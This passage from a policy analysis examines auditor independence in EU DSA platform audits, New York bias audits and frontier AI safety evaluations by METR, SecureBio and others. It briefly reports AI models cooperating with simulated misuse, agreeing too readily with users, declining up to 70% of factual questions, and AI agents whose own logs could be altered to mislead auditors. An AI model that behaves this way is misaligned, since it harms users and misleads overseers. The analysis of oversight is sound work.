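This is a strong argument, but the Commission shares the blame. Under its regulation, a platform can pass an audit against its own weak benchmarks, because an auditor who has remarks on the benchmarks but finds that the platform meets them should give a "positive with comments" conclusion.

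Auditors also made limited use of their access. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated that they gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithmic systems. The regulation requires auditors to test these systems directly only if they have reasonable doubts or consider tests necessary, which leaves them much the same discretion TÜV Rheinland had at PIP.

DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audit reports on eight platforms' duty to let influencers label advertising. All eight platforms passed, although their auditors interpreted the duty differently and some checked it more rigorously than others.

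### What the audits found

Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The figures below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), so they are an auditor's summary of its own and its competitors' work.

| Result | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
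|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Positive conclusions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative conclusions | 11% | 6% |

Auditors did report violations by the companies that paid them. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) states that every first-round report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. In the second round, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, though a single negative conclusion is normally enough for one.

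The auditors were strictest on duties that are easy to check. In the second round, 43% of services failed the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. Only 5% failed the duty to identify and assess systemic risks, and 9% failed the duty to reduce them. It is easier for an auditor to check whether a message mentions an appeal than to judge whether a platform has done enough to protect teenagers.

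Albert found that first-round auditors mostly avoided such judgements by checking procedures. For example, platforms must assess risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, rather than saying that a particular feature should have had an assessment.

KPMG interprets the fall in negative conclusions as steady improvement. Platforms may well have fixed some problems, but auditors may also have become more lenient, and the second round included four new services. The percentages in the table also exclude obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion, so a platform's record can look better if its auditor doesn't decide the hardest questions.

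Wikipedia kept its auditor and went from no negative conclusions to a higher share than any other service, a counterexample to the idea that auditors go easier on a client over time. That share may be inflated, because the auditor gave one verdict per article of the law and KPMG counted that verdict once for every obligation in the article.

### Obligations that auditors left open

In the second round, auditors reached no conclusion on the duty to identify and assess systemic risks for 18% of services, and on the duty to reduce them for 17%. KPMG attributes this to ongoing Commission investigations of several social media platforms. In the first round, EY declined to conclude on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG on six for TikTok.

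The accounting firms EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong to the European Contact Group, an industry group which advises that auditors should in many cases not reach a conclusion on an obligation the Commission is already investigating. The group says the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

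Holznagel sees no legal basis for skipping these obligations, and points out that EY itself said Facebook had cooperated fully. The Commission's regulation allows an auditor to reach no conclusion if it explains why it could not be confident enough. But an investigation is a poor reason for an auditor with full access to stop looking. The auditor would do better to treat it as grounds for doubt, which would require more testing.

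Rules on auditors' ties to their clients do little to prevent inconclusive audits. An auditor that reaches no conclusion still collects its fee and is unlikely to lose the client or be exposed as lenient. Regulators could change this by limiting the grounds on which an auditor can decline to reach a conclusion about an obligation.

Besides investigations, a lack of evidence can keep auditors from reaching conclusions. A legal right to see a company's records does not help if the company has not kept good ones. Zalando's auditors, for example, said they had too little evidence to form an opinion on many of the online retailer's obligations.

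### How X changed its auditor

FTI Consulting, by contrast, which audited the social network X in the first round, reached conclusions on the obligations under investigation, even though the Commission had been investigating X since December 2023. It was the only first-round auditor to find that a platform had violated its duties on systemic risk. Among other things, X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not give it to FTI.

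X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might reach a different view. It hired BDO for the second round. BDO reached no conclusion on the obligations under investigation and gave only positive conclusions, some with comments, on the rest. Its overall opinion was still negative because of the number of investigations. In December 2025, soon after the report came out, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency obligations, which the Commission had been investigating since 2023.

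Albert asks whether X's change of auditor amounts to "audit capture". The evidence is suggestive but comes from only one case. X may have had other reasons for changing firms, and some audit laws require companies to do so regularly. Only X and AliExpress switched auditors between the first two rounds, so most auditors that issued negative conclusions kept their clients. But those auditors had mostly criticised specific failures that a platform could fix, while FTI had criticised how X managed risk in general.

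X did not need to break any of the independence rules to replace a critical auditor. The DSA bans fees that depend on the result of an audit, but a provider that dislikes the result can hire a different auditor the next year, so an auditor's future fees can still depend on what it finds. The ten-year limit does not prevent this, because it only stops a provider from keeping the same auditor for longer than that.

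### The third round and ChatGPT

The third round of reports appeared in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes them as long, legalistic and often hard to understand, and the outlet that published it built an AI tool to search them. This makes publishing the reports a weaker safeguard, because few users or journalists will notice what an auditor has left out.

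The audits will soon cover ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the additional duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). Under the Commission's timetable, the first audit report on ChatGPT should be complete by about the end of 2027.

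The Commission's regulation already mentions chat functions based on large language models. It advises auditors to examine the provider's own controls first, then choose tests based on how strong those controls are. OpenAI will also supply the benchmarks for its audit. If its auditor follows the approach auditors took in the first round, the report will focus more on whether OpenAI has a process for assessing risks than on how ChatGPT behaves.

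### New York's bias audits

Local Law 144 prohibits employers and employment agencies in New York City from using certain automated hiring tools unless the tools have had a bias audit and candidates have received notice. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says enforcement began in July 2023.

A bias audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool recommends 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women for an interview, the impact ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's, or 0.7. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer may publish the 0.7 and keep using the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits cover only race and gender, so they would not detect bias against older or disabled applicants.

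The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the scope of the audit. They exclude anyone who:

- is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool;
- has an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor during the audit;
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company during the audit.

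The ban on past involvement with the tool has no time limit, so it prevents self-review more thoroughly than a cooling-off period would. The other exclusions apply only during the audit, so a firm could finish an audit in June and start a well-paid consulting project for the same employer in July. The rules also do not limit how many years an auditor may keep a client or explicitly ban fees that depend on the result.

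The law's more serious weakness is that it gives the auditor no right to inspect the tool or collect data. The employer or vendor normally supplies the figures, and an auditor can calculate impact ratios from a spreadsheet without seeing the software. If the spreadsheet omits a department where the tool rejected most women, even an auditor with no ties to the employer will report a misleading ratio.

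Employers also have considerable discretion over whether the law applies to them, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. It could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, since an employer without an audit might not be using a covered tool. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results may also have decided that the law did not apply to them.

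Enforcement has done little to resolve this uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had found one possible violation among 32 companies, but the Comptroller's team found 17 at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how DCWP handled complaints.

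Complaints are a poor way to detect violations of this law, because applicants often do not know software has screened them. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCWP agreed to most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement should lead to more audits, but the auditors will still depend on data from employers and vendors.

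### Rules on ties and control over the audit

The two laws differ more on access than on who chooses the auditor.

| Issue | Digital Services Act | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays | The platform | The employer or vendor |
| Other work for the client | Banned on audited matters for 12 months before and after | No general ban; no past or present role in the tool |
| Limit on consecutive years | Ten | None |
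| Fee that depends on the result | Banned | No explicit rule |
| Access to systems and data | Extensive legal rights | No legal right |
| Who decides whether the law applies | The Commission | The employer, in the first instance |
| Standard for the audit | Broad legal duties, with the platform's benchmarks | Fixed statistics, with no pass mark |

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading AI audits from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, and separately on whether the audited party could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest it receives. A separate firm paid by the audited company gets the second-highest grade for control, and they say most outside audits of algorithms are of this kind. For the top grade, someone other than the audited company must appoint and pay the auditor, and the auditor must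 have enforceable access rights.

The scale was designed for AI agents, but its logic also applies to hiring tools. A bias audit based on an employer's unverified spreadsheet would get a low grade for evidence, and stricter rules on the auditor's finances would not raise that grade. Giving auditors under Local Law 144 a right to draw data directly from the tool's records would probably do more good than forbidding more kinds of ties. DSA auditors already have such a right, but they would need clearer duties to use it and benchmarks that the platform does not write.

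### Who audits AI systems in the research literature

Legal requirements for independent auditors are still unusual in AI. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed research on AI audits that examine how the parts of a system work together or how the system interacts with its users and surroundings. They selected 58 of 4,259 documents, and those selected were published between 2019 and 2024. Most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor, and nearly 75% took an internal approach.

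The 75% figure is uncertain because over half the documents did not clearly identify the auditor. About two-thirds proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one, so the review is better evidence of how researchers think about these audits than of what companies do. It also excludes audits that test only an AI model, and its search ended in November 2024. Still, fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification, which suggests that the field had not yet adopted the basic safeguards of product certification.

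Davis and colleagues suggest that restricted access may explain why insiders play such a large role, since developers and managers can already see the data and the model. Outsiders often have to negotiate for access. In a 2021 audit of the hiring company Pymetrics, the outside researchers worked with the company to obtain information but examined only one product because they could not get access to the others.

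## Safety evaluations that AI developers run or commission

The developers of the most capable AI models do most of the safety testing themselves, and outside evaluators usually have to negotiate for access, much as the researchers at Pymetrics did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls these models "frontier" systems, meaning general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the state of the art. The AI Act does not require a notified body to examine such a model. Private contracts therefore govern much of what product law governs for notified bodies, and the public rarely sees their terms.

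### How developers test a model before release

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large AI developers, describes an assessment in which a developer's own teams first examine what the model can do, then whether the safeguards work.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. Its staff choose or write laboratory questions and test the model on them, ideally using a version without safety filters. They compare the score with a threshold in the company's own safety policy. If the score exceeds it, they test whether refusals and filters would keep users from getting this help. Managers then decide whether to release the model, and the company publishes a summary of the results.

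Outside evaluators see much less. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, reports that these evaluators can typically send a model inputs and read its outputs but cannot examine its internal workings. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, noted that when it evaluated OpenAI's o3 model, it had limited access to information important for interpreting the results. With poor access, an evaluator may miss a dangerous ability because it had too little time to learn how to prompt the model, or overestimate the danger because it could not see which safeguards the company planned to add.

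NIST lets manufacturers run some of their own cryptography tests, but a government server supplies the inputs and checks the outputs. An AI developer usually chooses the questions, grades the answers and sets the passing score itself. It also has no duty to keep its testers separate from the people who build and sell the model, whereas EU law requires that separation for accredited in-house bodies.

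### Decisions that a developer's interests can influence

A developer that has spent heavily on a model wants to start selling it and to avoid safeguards that annoy customers. These interests can influence at least six decisions:

- Which tests to run: the team tests for biological risks but leaves out a kind of cyberattack at which the model might do well.
- How hard to try: testers give the model one attempt and no tools, although a real attacker could use both tools and repeated attempts.
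- Where to set the threshold: the company words it vaguely, or raises it when a model comes close.
- How to read the result: managers treat a borderline score as a pass because the test "probably overstates" the risk.
- What to publish: the company reports its conclusion but withholds the figures behind it.
- When to test: outsiders receive the model a week before launch, when delay would be expensive.

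How hard testers try can greatly change a result. If a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A company can truthfully report the 20%, but the 89% is more relevant to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how much can depend on interpretation. The report used a survey of model use to argue about the risks of automated AI research. METR (2026) found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detailed questions, and cited earlier research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A team could make these mistakes honestly, but it has less reason to look for them if it hopes for a reassuring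 answer.

### What the EU code of practice requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks developers to involve outsiders in safety evaluations. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, those that pose "systemic risk".

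For each systemic risk, signatories commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test the model, as well as their own teams. Evaluators need expertise in the risk and adequate information security. After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of such evaluators free access for further testing. If these evaluators follow the rules, signatories may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings.

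A developer can skip outside testing before release in two cases. The first is when the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been assessed. The second is when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

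Both exceptions depend on the developer's own judgement. A developer can argue that a new model is similar to its predecessor, although an outside test should establish whether it is. The second exception is more likely to apply when evaluators are scarce, which weakens the requirement just when more scrutiny would be useful. It would be better for the AI Office to confirm that no evaluator was available than for the developer to decide this alone.

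The code asks for adequate access but does not specify what this means in practice. It also sets no cooling-off period or limit on an evaluator's income from one developer. However, it gives a public authority a way to look at the record later. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep their model documentation for at least 10 years after release and give the AI Office the latest version on request.

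### The industry's case for testing by developers

The Frontier Model Forum holds that internal teams should carry out the assessment and that third parties can add to it "where appropriate" by confirming a developer's results, making the methods more robust with an independent approach, or supplying expertise that the developer lacks. A virologist, for example, might judge whether a model's laboratory instructions would work.

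The practical case for this division of labour resembles the case for in-house laboratories, because employees know the model best and can test it throughout training. Giving many outsiders deep access also increases the chance that someone steals the model or leaks instructions for misusing it, and a small evaluator may have weaker security than the company it assesses.

These are good reasons for developers to test their models, but not for letting them decide when outside confirmation is appropriate. A company that can choose which claims outsiders check will tend to submit the ones it is confident about. Confirming a result also doesn't establish that the developer asked the right questions. If a test is too easy, an outsider who repeats it correctly will get the same reassuring answer.

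Brundage and colleagues argue that companies "checking their own homework" have a poor track record in other industries. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, calls third-party evaluators crucial to the trusted adoption of AI.

### What ties evaluators to developers

Fees are the most visible tie between evaluators and AI developers. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would place evaluators inside the company to test its models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly and acknowledged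 that pooled or government funding would be better.

Accenture is also an important Anthropic customer and, according to Stanciuc, the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the company's criteria for evaluators, who should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's fees. It is harder to argue that Accenture is operationally independent of Anthropic, because so many of its staff use Anthropic's software.

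Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, which creates a risk of self-review. If it recommends Claude to a bank and later finds a serious flaw in Claude, it has to tell the bank that the recommendation was poor. The EU's medical device rules would treat advice to the manufacturer as a conflict but contain much less about advice to the manufacturer's customers, because few notified bodies sell such advice.

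Evaluators that refuse fees may still accept computing credits, usually free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using a model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all worked with METR and given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens that an evaluator spends on testing the donor's model are little more than a cost of the test, but tokens for other research are closer to a subsidy, because losing them would make the evaluator's other work more expensive.

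Evaluators funded by donations don't need direct payment from the developer, but their donors can also have interests in AI companies. A foundation might hold shares in an AI company, or a donor might have become rich by working for one. Evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing their donors' names and refusing money from anyone with a large stake in the companies they assess.

Shares and job prospects can create conflicts of interest for individual evaluators. Someone who leaves a developer to become an evaluator may keep shares whose value depends on the next model's success. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer may hesitate to report results that could damage its reputation, especially since few other employers hire people with this expertise. A short cooling-off period would help with job offers, but an evaluator who holds shares would still have to sell them or place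 them beyond her control.

An acquisition can create such a tie for a whole organisation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads Anthropic's embedded evaluation, so an assessment of Faculty's independence has to cover Accenture's contracts too. Evaluators' contracts should require them to disclose a change of owner, and should let clients and regulators end an engagement that the change has compromised.

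Social ties are harder to regulate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR could not meet the independence rules for financial auditors, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

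The last objection is the most serious. An unpaid evaluator still needs the developer's permission to do its work. In the simple model of leniency from the Gujarat trial, V stood for the value of a client's future fees. For an unpaid evaluator, V is the value of future access, which may be very high if only five or six companies have models worth evaluating.

METR has been unusually open about this pressure. In early 2026 it assessed risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR's work relies on strong relationships with these companies and that this influenced the project's design and smaller decisions. METR let each company withdraw without public notice until the company approved the release of its information. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons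 between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is normally good practice. But an evaluator that applies a stricter standard to unflattering claims than to flattering ones will produce a biased report, even if every sentence is true. Allowing companies to withdraw silently is worse, because readers cannot tell whether a missing company declined to take part or left after seeing the findings.

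### The AEF-1 standard and SecureBio's practice

A group of outside evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum, has written a standard called AEF-1 for this kind of work. One of its members, SecureBio, tests models for biological risks and has published how it applies the standard:

- Access and resources: SecureBio tests versions as close as possible to the one the public will use, and asks for others without safety filters or safety training. It says in public if its access was insufficient.
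- Conflicts of interest: it sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment, never accepts funding that depends on the results, and discloses whether it received any.
- Autonomy: it chooses its methods and controls the analysis and the text of its public reports.
- Transparency: it discloses which tests it ran, with which settings, and for how long it had access.
- Sensitive information: developers can identify confidential business information for redaction but have no authority to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio states whether redactions materially affect its conclusions.

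SecureBio goes further than AEF-1 in some respects. It keeps some test questions entirely private and regularly compares a model's scores on these with its scores on the questions it shares. The two would probably differ if a developer had trained its model on the shared questions. SecureBio also withholds solutions and gives developers only summary scores, so they cannot adjust a model to particular questions. It publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, which makes it harder for a company to quote a favourable sentence out of context.

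Most of these practices protect the content of an assessment better than the evaluator's income. A dissatisfied developer can still hire a different evaluator next time under the rule on funding, as it can under the DSA's ban on fees that depend on the result. The published practices don't limit income from a single developer or require a cooling-off period, although SecureBio has a separate conflict of interest policy.

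SecureBio also checks its own compliance with AEF-1. A certifier that claims to follow ISO/IEC 17065 can expect an accreditation body to read its files and watch its auditors, but no comparable body checks AI evaluators. Until one does, the most useful parts of AEF-1 are those that readers can check themselves, such as disclosure of funding and access.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In METR's 2026 work on Anthropic, the company's powers over publication varied from project to project, depending on the terms of each engagement.

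| METR's work | Company's power over publication | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four developers, February to March | Could redact its own non-public information or withdraw silently; could not veto the public report | Some supporting details |
| Review of Anthropic's analysis of misalignment risk, published in October | Could veto the review or redact any part | Nothing |
| Assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic, published in November | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

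Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They agreed its terms before Anthropic announced its new policy on evaluators. Anthropic redacted the least from this review, although it had the most power over it. A company that has shown reviewers little has little to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of an assessment's independence.

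METR had much deeper access for the November assessment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic gave six METR evaluators access similar to an employee's and no longer had a veto over their findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff did the work of about two and a half full-time employees from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

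METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused around 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate depends largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The main analysis gave a growth rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

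Outsiders would need the underlying evidence to choose between these readings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and state whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

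This is much better than undisclosed redaction, because readers know that they are relying on METR's judgement and roughly where. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so METR's judgement is a poor substitute for evidence that others can examine.

In November, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the information was highly commercially sensitive and that the committee could not have it. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

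Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would help competitors and could make the race between developers more dangerous. These details are also valuable trade secrets, so Anthropic has both safety and commercial reasons to withhold them, and an outsider cannot tell which explains a particular redaction. EU product law handles this problem by requiring notified bodies to keep manufacturers' secrets from everyone except the authorities. A regulator with a similar right to read METR's full report could check the redactions without publishing the redacted text. A parliamentary committee is less suited to this role because its work is mostly public.

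METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public in August about the same subject. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed in tone. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested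 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Nothing in the public sentence was false, but the uncertainty in such an estimate is far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2, and readers could not tell how close the figure was to 2. An evaluator that could read only the public version could not have found this problem. METR's criticism, like its negative review of the February report, is also evidence against the claim that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. Neither resolves the objection about authority, because Anthropic still decided how much of the evidence to release and can decide whether to invite METR again.

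### Independence proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues want to replace such individual arrangements with a system of audits. They propose four assurance levels, based on how much confidence an audit can provide. At the first level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly examine a particular system. At the second, auditors use more non-public information and examine the organisation more broadly. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, since the top two are not yet feasible.

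Many of the safeguards proposed for auditors of AI developers resemble those for notified bodies and certifiers. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships. Cooling-off periods would apply to people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, and lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a favourable auditor. Auditors could also set their own criteria, which DSA auditors mostly failed to do, instead of using the company's.

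One benchmark would keep any single client below about 10 to 15% of an auditor's revenue, which is hard to achieve in a market with so few developers. An auditor whose only income was equal fees from its clients would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%, and more than ten to stay under 10%. If METR charged equal fees to the five companies it has worked with and had no other income, each would supply 20% of its revenue.

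A revenue limit also favours large firms. Accenture depends on Anthropic's software, but it could earn substantial fees from Anthropic and remain far below 10% of its revenue. A specialist with two clients and no other ties to them would exceed the limit. Regulators could therefore look more closely at auditors that exceed the limit, but should not treat staying below it as proof of independence. Specialists could meet the limit by taking on other work, such as testing smaller companies' products, as long as this did not include advising the developers they audit.

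At the higher assurance levels, someone other than the audited company would pay. This would remove the threat of losing fees that the Gujarat trial addressed, but a pooled fund could still be weak if contributing developers also choose the auditors. Even a well-designed fund does not guarantee access, and an auditor paid by a government but dependent on the developer's goodwill for access would have the same problem as METR.

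Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. Developers would have structured opportunities to correct factual errors. Audit conclusions would expire when the assumptions behind them no longer held, for instance after a major change to the model. The PIP case supports such expiry, since TÜV Rheinland's certificates remained in place after PIP stopped using the gel they were based on.

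Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or might audit AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and could benefit from mandatory audits. This is a reason to ask whether audits would find enough problems to justify their cost, though it does not make the proposals wrong. The proposed audits would also need far more evaluators than exist. METR took roughly 28 person-weeks to answer one set of questions about one company, Anthropic, and the audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms.

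### Grading independence on three dimensions

Ghanem and Al-Bander, who propose the 0 to 3 grades for control and evidence, add a third dimension for shared technology, which rules on fees and shareholdings do not cover. They point out that an auditor who uses AI may have the same blind spots as the system under audit.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the evidence can withstand |
|---|---|---|
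| 0 | The audited team reviews itself | Nothing: it is the AI agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Changes by the agent, but not by the company that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Later tampering, which would leave traces |
| 3 | Another party appoints and pays, with enforceable access rights | Fabrication too, because secure hardware vouches for how the record arose |

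For technology, the grade rises as the auditor's tools share fewer components with the audited system. These components include the underlying model, the data used to align it, its guardrails and its hosting. An auditor that uses the same model would get the lowest grade, and a check that uses no machine learning, such as a person repeating the work, would get the highest.

The mathematics shows why sharing a model matters. Let p be the probability that either the audited system or its AI auditor misses a fault, and ρ the correlation between their misses. If both have the same p, the probability that both miss the fault is

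p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If a developer and an auditor each miss a fault 20% of the time, and their misses are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. This rises to 12% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and to 20% if the correlation is 1, in which case the auditor catches nothing that the developer misses.

Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little. If their judgments have correlation ρ, n auditors are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them can be equivalent to more than two. A company that asks five copies of its own model to review a safety report will therefore get much less than five times the scrutiny of a single review.

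Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimate how well a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would work if it used a human team, a second agent and the provider's own logs. In their model, the audit reveals only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The model assumes, among other things, that the two agents share 90% of their failures and that the internal team has a 60% chance of reporting what it finds. The result therefore shows how quickly weaknesses can multiply, but it does not measure how often real audits fail.

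The lowest of the three grades counts because a fully independent auditor can still reach a false conclusion from logs the company has altered. The grades do not show how much of the system a record covers, and a log that is impossible to forge might still omit half the test runs, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to declare coverage separately.

METR's November assessment would be hard to place on this scale. For control, METR falls between the top two grades, because Anthropic did not pay it but did invite it and could withdraw its access. The evidence came mostly from Anthropic's internal records, which suggests a 1. If METR used Claude to analyze data, that analysis would also share technology with the systems being assessed, although METR's staff could repeat important steps themselves. The overall grade would be 1 at best.

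An internal team working from the same records would also get a 1, even though METR was freer to disagree with Anthropic in public. The three separate grades are therefore more useful than the lowest one. They also suggest what to fix first, since METR's overall grade would rise with better evidence but not with a different source of funding. However, the scale was designed for audits of AI agents, and much of METR's evidence consisted of interviews and business data that secure hardware could not have authenticated.

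### Tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a different kind of outside testing, in which each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models. They published the results in August. Both relaxed some safeguards outside the models so that these would not interfere with the tests.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. All the models except o3 sometimes agreed too readily with users. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they followed the right instructions well when instructions conflicted, but resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models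 declined to answer up to 70% of questions, which limited false answers but made the models less useful.

A competitor has advantages that most evaluators lack. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, both had skilled staff, plenty of computing power and tests they had refined on their own models, and neither needed the other's fees. Because each used its own tests, the exercise could also reveal problems that the model's developer had not thought to look for.

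But both companies had a commercial interest in the outcome. Under Article 31 of the AI Act, a notified body with commercial ties to a provider's competitor could not assess that provider. A competitor may be too harsh, for example by choosing tests on which its own models do well. It may also be too lenient, because the other company is about to publish results on its models. National accreditation bodies face the same temptation to be lenient when they evaluate one another. Both companies also had another reason to be lenient, since both could lose if the public came to see AI in general as unsafe.

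Anthropic reported that a competitor's model did as well as or better than its own, which suggests that the published results were not a marketing exercise. The results are still hard to compare because each company knew its own models better and had more access to them. OpenAI warned against treating the results as exact comparisons. Tests that a company has used to improve its own models may also make those models look better than they are.

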